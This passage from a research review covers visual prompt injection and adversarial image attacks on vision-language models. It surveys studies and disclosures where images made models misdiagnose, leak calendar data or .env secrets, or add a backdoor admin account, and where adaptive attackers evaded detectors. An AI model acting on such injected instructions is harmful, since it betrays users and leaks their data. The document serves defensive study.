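The models read these images poorly even without an attack, failing to identify the organ in 20% to 41% of cases. The injection made the results much worse. It was less effective when placed in the preceding image than in the prompt or the image under examination.

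Clusmann and colleagues also compared large high-contrast lettering with faint lettering and tiny lettering. All three had similar effects on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, faint lettering reduced the share of missed lesions from 58% to 33%, which was still about twice the rate without an injection. On Claude 3 Opus, it reduced the share from 69% to 14%, lower than the 35% the model missed without an injection. The faint text evidently did no harm there, and the drop below the normal rate shows how much chance can affect results from 18 cases.

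The increase in the miss rate ranged from 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61 for tissue slides. With only three patients per image type, this is weak evidence that some types are more vulnerable than others.

### One wrong word on a skin image

The models in that study are now old, but a test from April 2026 found an even larger effect on newer ones. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested the live versions of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through their ordinary websites. They uploaded magnified images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles and asked each model to choose between benign and malignant.

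In the attack, they put the wrong one of these two words in small letters in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata (information stored with the picture), or in both. Each model assessed each image three times.

| Model | Correct, no added word | Correct, word in the image | Correct, word in the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |
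| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 1.9% | 0% |

Güler and colleagues call this prompt injection, but the word gave the models no instruction and was instead a misleading label. As expected of a label, it hardly changed the models' accuracy on other questions, such as the patient's sex and where on the body the mole was. Accuracy on those questions averaged 45.9% without the word and 44.3% with it.

GPT-4o had mostly resisted misleading labels when Cao and colleagues tested it on ordinary objects. The difference is likely due in part to melanomas being harder for a model to recognise than objects such as chairs. Guessing would have been right half the time in this test, so the models had little visual evidence to weigh against the label. Medical images also often carry genuine annotations, so it is often reasonable for a model to rely on text in the corner.

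The models' stated confidence stayed about the same on average or rose, and they repeated the same wrong diagnosis in at least 98% of cases. Asking again would therefore not have revealed the problem.

This was a worst case because the attacker knew the correct diagnosis and always supplied the opposite one. An attacker who didn't know the diagnosis would sometimes add the right word. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also unsafe without any attack, since it missed 22 of the 26 melanomas.

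### Text added to surgical video

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested whether it matters how long false text stays on screen. They gave four models eight kinds of task, such as finding polyps or checking whether a surgical sponge was visible, using 100 recorded clips. No operation depended on the answers. The text appeared briefly at the start or end of a clip, for part of it, or throughout. The table shows the share of correct answers.

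| Model | No text | At the start | At the end | Part of the clip | Throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |

Brief text did less damage than text that stayed on screen, but Qwen2.5-VL still lost 31 percentage points when the text appeared only at the start. A few misleading frames can outweigh the correct ones even when a model processes the whole clip.

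The researchers then looked more closely at bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised real bleeding in 100% of trials without added text, 77% when a false statement that there was no bleeding stayed on screen throughout, and 93% when the text looked like ordinary device information. For o4-mini-high, the rate fell from 80% to 50% with either kind of text. A false statement that there was bleeding also misled Qwen2.5-VL, which correctly reported no bleeding in 70% of trials without the text and 3% with it. The test used only ten clips with bleeding and ten without, so small differences between models mean little.

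When asked to reason in steps, the models also made mistakes about the flow and amount of blood before giving the wrong final answer. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues take this as a sign that the text disrupts the models' perception. But a model might instead write its intermediate steps to agree with the text, and we can't tell which happened from the steps alone.

### Written and computed attacks on the same kinds of medical image

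Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, tried both routes on 18 cancer cases. For the computed attack, they used open models to make perturbations and then tested them on other models. These are the success rates:

| Model | Prompt injection | Transferred perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
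| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

Prompt injection did better on every model, though by only one percentage point on MedGemma, an open model trained for medicine. When the researchers computed perturbations directly on MedGemma, more than 80% succeeded. In Zhu's experiment with pets, writing was also the more effective attack when the attacker lacked the target's weights.

The results come from a short conference abstract, which does not give the perturbation budget. The injections included typed text as well as text in images, so the comparison is partly between changing the prompt and changing the image. The study did not test adversarial patches.

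A model that resists one attack may not resist the other. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most vulnerable to prompt injection but one of the two least vulnerable to transferred perturbations.

### Image patches in screenshots

An assistant that operates a computer takes a screenshot, decides what to do and writes commands for software to carry out. Aichberger and colleagues tested patches against such an assistant in Windows Agent Arena, an environment for testing assistants on Windows tasks. They used open Llama 3.2 models with full white-box access.

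The patch, placed in a desktop background or a picture in a social media post, covered about a seventh of the screen. The researchers wanted the assistant to write a program that would either exhaust the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model wrote the whole program exactly.

A screen parser marks the buttons, text and pictures in a screenshot before the model receives it. A patch has to work despite changes in these marks, the user's request and the screen's contents. The next table gives the range of results across the two harmful programs and, except in the last row, both locations. A model always picks its most probable next token at the predictable setting and sometimes picks less probable ones at the random setting.

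| Test | Predictable setting | Random setting |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for one screen: same screen, new requests | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| Patch for one screen: new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Patch for many screens: new screens and requests | 100% | 75–90% |
| The same, with a different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Patch for many screens: new screens, after several steps of a task | 42–67% | 38–45% |

A patch computed for one screen failed on any other, even if only the desktop icons had moved. Computing one patch for 12 screens and 12 requests together solved this problem but took much longer. In the desktop setting, the rounds of adjustment rose from 600 to 20,000.

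The last row is closest to normal use. The assistant first had to open a browser and find the social media site, which added a record of those steps to its context. The researchers then inserted the patch into the screenshot. The patch worked in roughly half of the trials, although they had computed it without that record.

Aichberger and colleagues also computed one patch on three Llama models together. It worked on all three in at least 92% of trials but failed on a fourth model from the same family. A patch posted online would therefore work only against assistants running one of the models used to make it. The researchers also assumed that no icon covered the patch and that the post appeared first in the feed.

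The researchers argue that even a very low success rate could matter if hundreds of millions of people used such assistants. A patch could also make the assistant share the post, which would spread the attack to others, though the researchers did not test this.

### Images that misled browsers and coding assistants

Several disclosures describe written instructions in images that worked on products. In each case, researchers staged the attack themselves.

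In one demonstration, the security company Trail of Bits attacked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, with a picture whose hidden instructions appeared only after software had shrunk it for the model. According to Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems*, the assistant sent entries from a Google calendar to an outside email address. It didn't ask the user first because a setting approved such actions automatically. Requiring approval would have given the user a chance to stop the leak, but would not have prevented the injection itself.

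This attack has features of both main types. The attacker computes pixels that hide a message until the software shrinks the image, and the model then receives readable words. The attacker therefore has to know how the software shrinks images, but doesn't need the model's weights.

On October 1, 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave told Perplexity about a similar weakness in its Comet browser, which lets users ask questions about screenshots of web pages. Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* how Comet followed instructions written on a page in colours too faint for users to notice. The instructions could make the assistant misuse its browser tools while the user was logged into email or a bank. Brave published the details on October 21, and its timeline doesn't mention a fix.

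Brave competes with Comet and has a commercial interest in such findings, but it also published a demonstration. Chaikin and Sahib could not tell whether Comet used separate software to extract the text from the screenshot. If it did, the model received the instructions as ordinary text rather than as image vectors. The user would be in the same danger either way, but a text filter could have checked the extracted words.

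The same post describes a weakness in another browser, Fellou, that required no image. Fellou partly resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a web page. The user only had to ask the assistant to go to the page. Brave reported this on August 20, 2025, and again lists no fix.

Two disclosures in July 2026 concerned assistants that write software. The first came from DeepKeep, which sells security for AI systems and named its attack InkJect. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports that DeepKeep placed an image with hidden instructions in a public collection of code. When a developer then asked a model to add a simple information page to a website, the model also added a login system with an administrator account, which gave the attacker full access.

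DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian news article, *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, that all four followed hidden instructions they would have refused as plain text. Davison notes that success rates varied between models, but neither report gives the rates. DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about the weakness, and neither report mentions a fix.

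The second disclosure, Ghostcommit, exploited the way programmers review changes to a shared project. Someone who wants to make a change submits a pull request, a proposal that people and AI tools may review before it is accepted. In this attack, an accepted pull request contained an image with instructions, which a coding assistant later followed while doing another task. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes the attack as a proof of concept.

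The instructions made the assistant leak the project's .env file, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. According to the Cyber Security News article *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, two AI reviewing tools, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, caught the attack when its instructions were in plain text. They missed it when the harmful part was in the image, and the attack worked because only the assistant acted on that image.

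NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* credits Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City with finding the problem. It describes the problem as a gap in how projects review changes, not a flaw in one program. Updating a single product would therefore not remove it everywhere.

The disclosures show that image injections could work on commercial products, including some built on models released in 2026. The researchers chose the task and made sure the assistant would process the image, so the disclosures don't show how often an attack would succeed against people who had not agreed to take part.

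### Has anyone used an image this way maliciously?

None of these disclosures reports a victim. OffSeq's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, an entry in a security threat feed, lists no known malicious use of the Comet weakness.

This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. In the InkJect demonstration, the developer received a working website and had no obvious reason to look for an extra account. If someone later misused that account, investigators might find the intrusion without tracing it to a picture a model had processed weeks earlier.

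## Can people or software notice the attacks?

To notice an attack, someone has to see that a picture contains something extra and then recognise it as hostile. A square of coloured noise on a photograph is easy to see, but a viewer may take it for a damaged file. Viewers may also assume that a building's owner put up an easily readable sign marking the roof as safe for landing.

How visible an attack is depends on its form. A conspicuous patch uses whatever colours work best, while a faint patch stays close to the colours it covers. Text can also be plainly legible or almost match its background.

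### Similarity scores and human viewers

Researchers often rely on a similarity score when they call a change invisible. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) describes pictures altered within a budget of 16/255 as "visually indistinguishable" from the originals and reports an SSIM score of 0.990, where identical pictures score 1. Such a score averages over the whole picture, so it can stay high when a bright sticker covers 1% of a photograph, even though anyone would see the sticker. Ai and colleagues also base their argument that patches are less disturbing than full-image noise on how much of the picture changes, not on what viewers noticed.

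Two tests of whether viewers notice full-image perturbations gave very different results. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people online whether photographs of birds contained a perturbation. The participants missed most changes of 1/255, but spotted more than half at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, viewers spotted only 27.4% of altered pictures at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. They judged 93.1% and 98% of clean pictures correctly.

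Redgrave and Czajka's participants had an advantage because they saw examples first and then saw each photograph in five versions, one clean and four altered. Participants who tended to answer "altered" would also have raised the detection rate. *SCOOTER* (2025), a proposed procedure for such tests, assigns pictures at random, so a participant may never see both the clean and altered versions of the same picture. It also includes six attention checks and excludes anyone who fails two or more.

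How noticeable an attack is depends on the method as well as the budget. Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures altered by four methods, all with a budget of 16/255. Participants picked out 84% of the AnyAttack pictures but only 32% of those made with the researchers' own method. The percentages are useful for comparing the methods, but they don't show how often people would notice each one. The researchers told participants that half of the pictures were altered and asked them to choose 20, but all 40 were altered, so the average had to be 50% however visible the changes were.

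### Patches that people see and patches they miss

*IAP* (2025) tested patches on 28 people with a background in machine learning, who saw each altered picture next to its clean copy. They identified the altered picture 94.5% of the time when the patch was conspicuous, but only 4.2% of the time when the patch was faint and designed to escape notice. Both kinds of patch attacked image classifiers, so the result doesn't show whether one this faint could control a vision-language model's answer.

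*SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) tested patterns that change the behaviour of vision-language models. The patterns were made by taking ordinary-looking picture frames and changing the pixels in the border by at most 32/255. Fifteen volunteers compared pairs of images and chose the more suspicious one. They chose the altered frame over the original 60% of the time, where 50% would mean the two looked equally suspicious. The 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 77%, so the altered frames may look somewhat more suspicious than the originals. Volunteers chose four earlier kinds of attack image, including noisy pictures and pages of text, over the ordinary frame 75% to 94% of the time.

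*MIRAGE* (2026) presents an attack that blends a computed pattern into part of a web page. Thirty people looked at pairs of screenshots and said which one looked malicious. They chose a simpler attack in 54 of 60 pairs, and the blended pattern received eight votes in the whole test. But every pair contained two attacks, so the result shows which one people found more suspicious, not whether they would notice the blended pattern by itself.

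A patch can also be easy to see without looking like an attack. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) describes natural-looking patches, some printed on T-shirts, that interfere with systems for locating people in images. Some of the 114 people surveyed rated these patches as more natural than real images.

### Text that passes as part of the scene

The closest evidence on whether people notice legible text comes from *SusBench* (2025), a study of manipulative web design, not prompt injection. *SusBench* added pop-ups, protection plans and promotional offers to shopping websites. In interviews afterwards, 25 of 29 participants said they believed these came from the sites themselves. Nobody had told them to look for additions, which makes this test more realistic than most of the others.

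An instruction addressed to an AI model would probably look stranger on a shopping page than another special offer. A misleading label might not look out of place, but Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o rather than people to rate how natural their labels looked.

None of the viewer studies cited here tested faint text. Zhu limited the contrast of the letters with a perturbation budget, but this does not measure how many people could read them. The results for full-image noise at 16/255 may not apply to faint text, because people may recognise letters more easily than scattered noise.

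### Software that looks for injected instructions

A detector's detection rate is the share of hostile inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags.

To detect injected text in an image, software usually starts with text recognition, which converts the drawn letters into ordinary text. A classifier then estimates how likely the text is to contain an injected instruction, and the software blocks the image if the score is above a threshold. *SnapGuard* (2026) combines text recognition with statistics about the image itself, with a threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. A developer can also ask a vision-language model whether an image contains an attack, so that the model does both steps at once.

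*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 2,022 hostile and 948 clean images from tests of web assistants. The table separates attacks that add visible material to a page from those that make faint changes to its pixels. Each range in the table covers several attacks.

| Detector | Visible additions caught | Faint pixel changes caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
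| GPT-4o, asked to judge the image | 75–94% | 0–3% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, trained as a detector | 11–58% | 6–9% | 9.3% |
| JailGuard, which compares answers | 4–8% | 4–13% | 4.5% |
| Five detectors, alarm if any one flags | 84–100% | 12–29% | 13.8% |

GPT-4o caught most of the visible additions, including 78% of screenshots in which the attacker had made the injected element nearly transparent. But it missed almost all the faint pixel changes, which contain no words for it to read. Detectors used in combination caught more attacks but wrongly flagged nearly one in seven clean images.

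The same study tested detectors that take text instead of images. They caught at most 8% of hostile texts without an explicit instruction. A misleading label, such as the word "benign" on a skin image, also contains no instruction, so this kind of screening would probably miss it.

Finding the instruction also helps only if the software then keeps it from the model. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested a filter in which GPT-5-mini transcribed an image and left out any injections it found. Attacks still succeeded 38%, 19% and 46% of the time on three models, probably in part because the models received the cleaned transcript along with the original image, which still contained the injected words.

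Blocking all text would not work, because about half the pictures in LAION-2B, a very large web collection, contain text (*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, 2025). Many harmless pages also contain commands, such as "Sign in to continue". *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) therefore includes some screenshots with added text that agrees with the user's task and others with added text that conflicts with it. A detector that flags every command will do badly on this test.

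The choice of clean test images can make a detector look better than it is. *MPIDetector* (2026) reports that three language models raised no false alarms on 1,072 clean images. Some of those images came from a collection of yoga poses, which are much easier to recognize as harmless than web pages full of buttons and notices.

### Comparing answers across altered copies

JailGuard makes several altered copies of an image, has a model describe each one and raises an alarm if the descriptions differ too much. Small alterations can break a computed pattern, as some of the noise and compression tests showed, but an ordinary photograph of a dog should produce much the same description each time. Legible text should also survive small alterations, so the method is poorly suited to detecting prompt injection.

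In Liu, Wang and colleagues' test, JailGuard also did badly on faint pixel changes, which it should have been better at finding. The researchers used MiniGPT-4 to describe the copies, but the attackers had computed the patterns for other models. If a pattern had no effect on MiniGPT-4, its answers would probably have varied little. A detector that used the model under attack might do better, but it would have to run that model several times for each picture.

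*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that measures how strongly an image matches a collection of general phrases and how stable those matches are when the image changes slightly. The detector then compares the results with those for clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it on models like CLIP, which don't write answers.

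### Signs inside the model

A company that runs its own model can also examine the numbers the model computes before it answers. *HiddenDetect* (2025) checks them for activity associated with refusal, which may appear even when the model goes on to answer a harmful request. In tests on LLaVA-1.6, the resulting refusal scores separated harmful from harmless requests best in the later middle layers. By the final layer, many harmful requests had lower scores than harmless ones.

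A computed image can suppress the signal such a detector needs. Bissenali and colleagues measured how well activity along a "refusal direction" separated harmful from harmless requests in Qwen2.5-VL, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell from 0.99 with an ordinary frame around the picture to 0.55 with a frame computed to prevent refusal.

The same researchers could detect their frames if they knew which internal direction each one affected. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector monitoring the right direction flagged the frames on 91% to 100% of prompts. When it monitored a random direction, the typical rate was between 6% and 49%, depending on the frame. A defender would not usually know in advance which behaviour an attacker wanted to change, though monitoring several directions might help.

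### Looking for unusual regions

Other detectors search for a region that looks unusual or has an unusually strong effect on the network. This approach suits conspicuous patches, because the pattern that makes a patch effective also tends to make it statistically unusual.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) trained simple classifiers on features from image networks to recognise patches. Accuracy was mostly between 86% and 100% on types of patch included in training. An attacker can design a new type, so these results probably overstate how well the classifiers would detect real attacks.

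Designers have also tested region detectors against attackers who know how the detectors work. *SpaNN* (2025) reports that as these attackers tried harder to evade its detector, their patches lost effectiveness faster than the detector lost accuracy in finding them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that informed attackers easily bypassed one defence, SAC, but had little effect on another, PAD. These results are encouraging for vision-language models, but they don't give error rates for them, because all these tests used networks that classify or locate objects.

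### Attackers who know the detector

The clearest test of informed attackers on web assistants used legible text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used pop-ups that resembled ordinary requests to sign in or confirm something. The harmful part was the button's destination, which did not appear in the screenshot. The paper tested two assistants based on Qwen3-VL-8B, one that received only screenshots and one that also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

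In the first test, the attacker used the same pages against every detector. In the second, the attacker knew how the detector worked and could revise each page up to ten times. The table shows how often the assistant completed the harmful action before the detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | Screenshots only, fixed pages | Screenshots only, informed attacker | With page elements, fixed pages | With page elements, informed attacker |
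|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not applicable | 89.3% | not applicable |
| WARD-2B | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |

WARD-2B, a small vision-language model trained to detect attacks, hardly helped even against the fixed pages. SnapGuard stopped most of those, but an informed attacker got past it about four times in five. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity, not from detecting that the requests were deceptive.

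Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every attack on the fixed pages, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the assistant that used only screenshots and to 76.7% for the other assistant. It had evidently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Harmful and harmless pop-ups are hard to tell apart because a screenshot can show the same button whether it leads to a real sign-in page or an attacker's.

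Informed attackers also reduced detection in *WAInjectBench*. When Liu, Wang and colleagues reworded one set of injected texts by hand, the detection rate of PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o to judge a text, fell from 70% to 36%.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that one image in 100,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of hostile images but flags 1% of clean ones. For every 100,000 images:

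- real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Catching every hostile image would hardly change this, but lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about one alarm in 106 real. If attacks were more common, with one image in 100 hostile, about half of the original detector's alarms would be real.

Published tests usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a detector would meet in ordinary use. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes another detector that examines internal activity. Its tests use equal numbers of clean and hostile images, with a target of flagging 2% of the clean ones. If a detector with that false-alarm rate caught 95% of attacks, about 98% of its alarms in such a test would be real. If one image in 100,000 were hostile, only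 about one alarm in 2,100 would be real.

Small tests can't establish that false alarms are rare enough. *MPIDetector* reported zero false alarms on 1,072 images, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.28%, or 280 false alarms per 100,000 clean images. The rate per page can also be much higher than the rate per item. One combination of text detectors in *WAInjectBench* flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. Pages contained nearly seven of these on average, so Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the combination would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages.

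### Which form is easier to detect

| Form | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous patch | Easy to see, but not always recognised as an attack | Often detectable if the type is familiar, though the evidence comes from simpler image networks |
| Faint patch | Very hard to see in the best test | Difficult from the picture alone, easier with access to the model and knowledge of the attack's aim |
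| Legible text | Easy to read, but may pass as part of the page or scene | Fairly easy if it gives an explicit instruction, hard if it resembles an ordinary notice or label |
| Faint text | Untested in the studies cited here | Sometimes detectable, since GPT-4o flagged 78% of one nearly transparent type |

People are most likely to notice a conspicuous patch and least likely to notice a faint one. Software is most likely to catch an explicit written instruction. It has the most trouble with faint computed patterns and with text that looks like a normal part of the page, and an attacker who knows the detector can make detection even harder.

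When an assistant acts on its own screenshots without showing them to the user, only software could detect any of these forms of attack.

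## What reduces the damage when an attack is not noticed?

No detector catches every attack, so developers also try to limit the damage from missed attacks. They can alter the image before the model receives it, make the vision encoder less sensitive to small changes, train the language model to disregard instructions from third parties, or restrict which actions the surrounding software will carry out. The first two mainly address computed patterns, and the third mainly addresses written instructions. Restricting the software can help against both, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker misled the model.

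### Voting over altered copies of the image

Sun and colleagues designed SmoothVLM as a defence against adversarial patches. It makes several copies of a picture and blacks out a random share of the pixels in each, between 5% and 20% in their tests. The vision-language model answers separately for each copy. A second language model then checks whether each answer means the same as the text the attacker wanted, and SmoothVLM returns one of the answers from the larger group, matching or not.

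The chance that the defence succeeds depends on how often blacking out pixels defeats the attack on a single copy:

P(success) = the sum, for t from N/2 to N, of C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

Here N is the number of copies, α is the chance that a single copy escapes the attack, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the defense has a 99.4% chance of success if α is 80%, but only about a 3% chance if α is 20%. The vote therefore makes the defense less likely to succeed if the attack survives on most copies.

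The calculation assumes that blacking out enough of a patch nearly always stops it from working. SmoothVLM has to black out pixels across the whole image because the defender doesn't know where the patch is. The calculation therefore also assumes that losing pixels outside the patch does little to weaken the defence. Sun and colleagues checked the first assumption on their own patches but did not prove it for every patch an attacker might compute.

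With ten copies, patches that had all worked before succeeded less than 5% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. Across LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, between 67.3% and 95.0% of the answers had the same meaning as the answer for the original picture, so up to about a third were still wrong or different. These figures come from attacked pictures, so they don't measure how much the method harms answers about ordinary ones. The method also multiplies the computing needed for each answer, though ten copies took less than a minute to process.

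Sun and colleagues also computed patches designed to work despite the blacking out, and almost all of them failed. They argue that a serious attempt would take at least ten times as long as an ordinary attack, which took half an hour. The obstacle is computing time, so an attacker with more computing power might do better.

A bigger practical problem is that the judge in these tests compared each answer with the attacker's target text, which a real defender would not have. A defender could instead have the judge look for harmful content or compare the answers with each other, but the published success rates don't apply to those versions.

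Voting also works poorly against large lettering. A computed patch usually depends on many pixels having particular values together, so removing a random tenth of them can ruin its effect. A letter 40 pixels high keeps its outline after the same removal, and the model can probably still read it in every copy. If the model follows the instruction each time, the attacker wins the vote. Sun and colleagues did not test lettering, but the patches with readable words in Bailey and colleagues' experiment survived heavy noise.

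SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to full-image perturbations, as its designers acknowledge. To counter these, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) added random noise to the picture before the model received it (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*). With the ordinary CLIP encoder, LLaVA's scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders, and its scores on clean pictures hardly changed. The noise raised the similarity between the attacked picture's vectors and the clean picture's from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

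The improvement from adding noise held when attackers averaged over many noisy versions of the image while computing it, but not when they had full access to the defence and adapted to it. Noise is therefore an easy protection for a company whose attackers don't know how it prepares images.

### Training the vision encoder on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers attack a network while they train it and teach it to respond correctly anyway. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied this to the CLIP encoder with the following objective:

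ψ̂ = the encoder ψ′ with the lowest total, over pictures x, of the largest squared distance between ψ′(z) and ψ(x) for any z within ε of x

Here ψ is the original encoder and z is a slightly altered copy of the clean picture x. The new encoder has to give every such copy nearly the same vectors that the original encoder gives x. The rest of the model was trained on those vectors, so developers can swap in the new encoder without retraining anything else. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computing used to train the original CLIP.

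All 150 targeted attacks at a budget of 4/255 made LLaVA-1.5 output the attacker's sentence when it used the ordinary encoder, but none did when it used an encoder trained at that budget. The new encoder also resisted disruption better. It raised LLaVA's average of caption scores and question accuracy from 1.0 to 26.3 under attack, but lowered it from 76.2 to 65.0 on clean pictures. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, a serious loss for anyone who uses a model to read documents.

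The new encoder also helped against the jailbreak images that Qi and colleagues devised. At an attack budget of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful requests when it used the ordinary encoder and 15 when it used the new one. At 64/255, the figures were 36 and 23. With the new encoder, LLaVA complied with 13 requests even without an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that stronger attacks might succeed more often.

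In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained encoders against attacks from the start on about a billion captioned pictures, far more than earlier work had used. They then also trained the complete LLaVA model on attacked images. At a budget of 16/255, targeted attacks succeeded 65% of the time on LLaVA with the Robust CLIP encoder and 3.3% of the time on their most resistant model. That model scored 108.6 for captions on clean COCO pictures, compared with 121.7 for ordinary LLaVA. A version with the new encoder but no further training on attacked images scored 120.1, though its encoder was larger than CLIP, which may have helped.

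Malik and colleagues made a fairer comparison with an encoder the same size as CLIP. Other researchers had trained this encoder to resist attacks, using a very large collection of captioned pictures. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's average CIDEr scores for captions and average accuracy on questions. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 8/255.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
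|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Robust CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder trained at large scale | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The newer encoder performs much better than Robust CLIP under attack and loses less performance on clean images. But attacks still cut the caption score of the version in the last row by more than half and its accuracy by about two fifths.

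Training LLaVA on attacked images helped only when its encoder was already resistant. When Malik and colleagues tried it with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the scores under attack were zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues had the same problem and describe the resulting model as completely crashed.

Another group has reduced the loss of accuracy on clean pictures without large-scale training. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports versions of CLIP that are 64% to 67% accurate on them, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier resistant encoders and 69.8% for ordinary CLIP. One version that needs no training is 48.4% accurate under attack, about the same as an earlier encoder that needed training. These results are for CLIP by itself, not for a model that writes answers.

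An encoder that resists computed changes may not be more reliable in other difficult conditions. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* found that Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with naturally misleading pictures.

### Why a resistant encoder still lets instructions through

Adversarial training teaches an encoder to give two pictures similar vectors if no pixel value differs by more than a set limit. In these tests the limit was 8 levels out of 255, but black letters on a white wall change some pixel values by the full 255. The encoder also has to give different vectors to a wall with words and a wall without them, or the model could not read signs. If the model reads an attacker's instruction correctly, the encoder is working as intended, and the failure is that the language model follows the instruction.

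Very faint lettering may be an exception. Zhu's faintest instructions stayed within a budget of 8/255, so an encoder trained to ignore changes of that size might not read them. Malik and colleagues did not test this. Adversarial patches can change pixels by any amount, so the results for full-image perturbations don't show how well these encoders would resist patches.

Making an encoder resistant may also make computed attacks more likely to put written words in the image. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their most resistant models at 16/255, the altered pictures seemed to contain parts of the target sentence. Words had appeared similarly in Bailey and colleagues' movable patches.

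Developers can make an encoder less sensitive to misleading labels by reducing its ability to read. *Dyslexify* (2025) does this without retraining, by switching off the parts of CLIP that pass on information about text. This improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on pictures with misleading words and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary pictures. The method could suit a system that only classifies skin images, but it would be a poor choice for one that has to read invoices.

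A better language model can also compensate for a vision encoder that is easily misled by written words. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,162 photographs of objects beside handwritten notes that name something else. Models had to choose between the object and the written word.

| Model | Correct, word covered | Correct, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
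| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All three LLaVA models use the same vision encoder, so the largest model's improvement must come from the rest of the model. Size alone doesn't explain it, since the 13-billion-parameter version did no better than the smallest.

### Training the language model to disregard strangers

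Training a model to rank instructions by source is aimed at prompt injection, so it does little about misleading labels.

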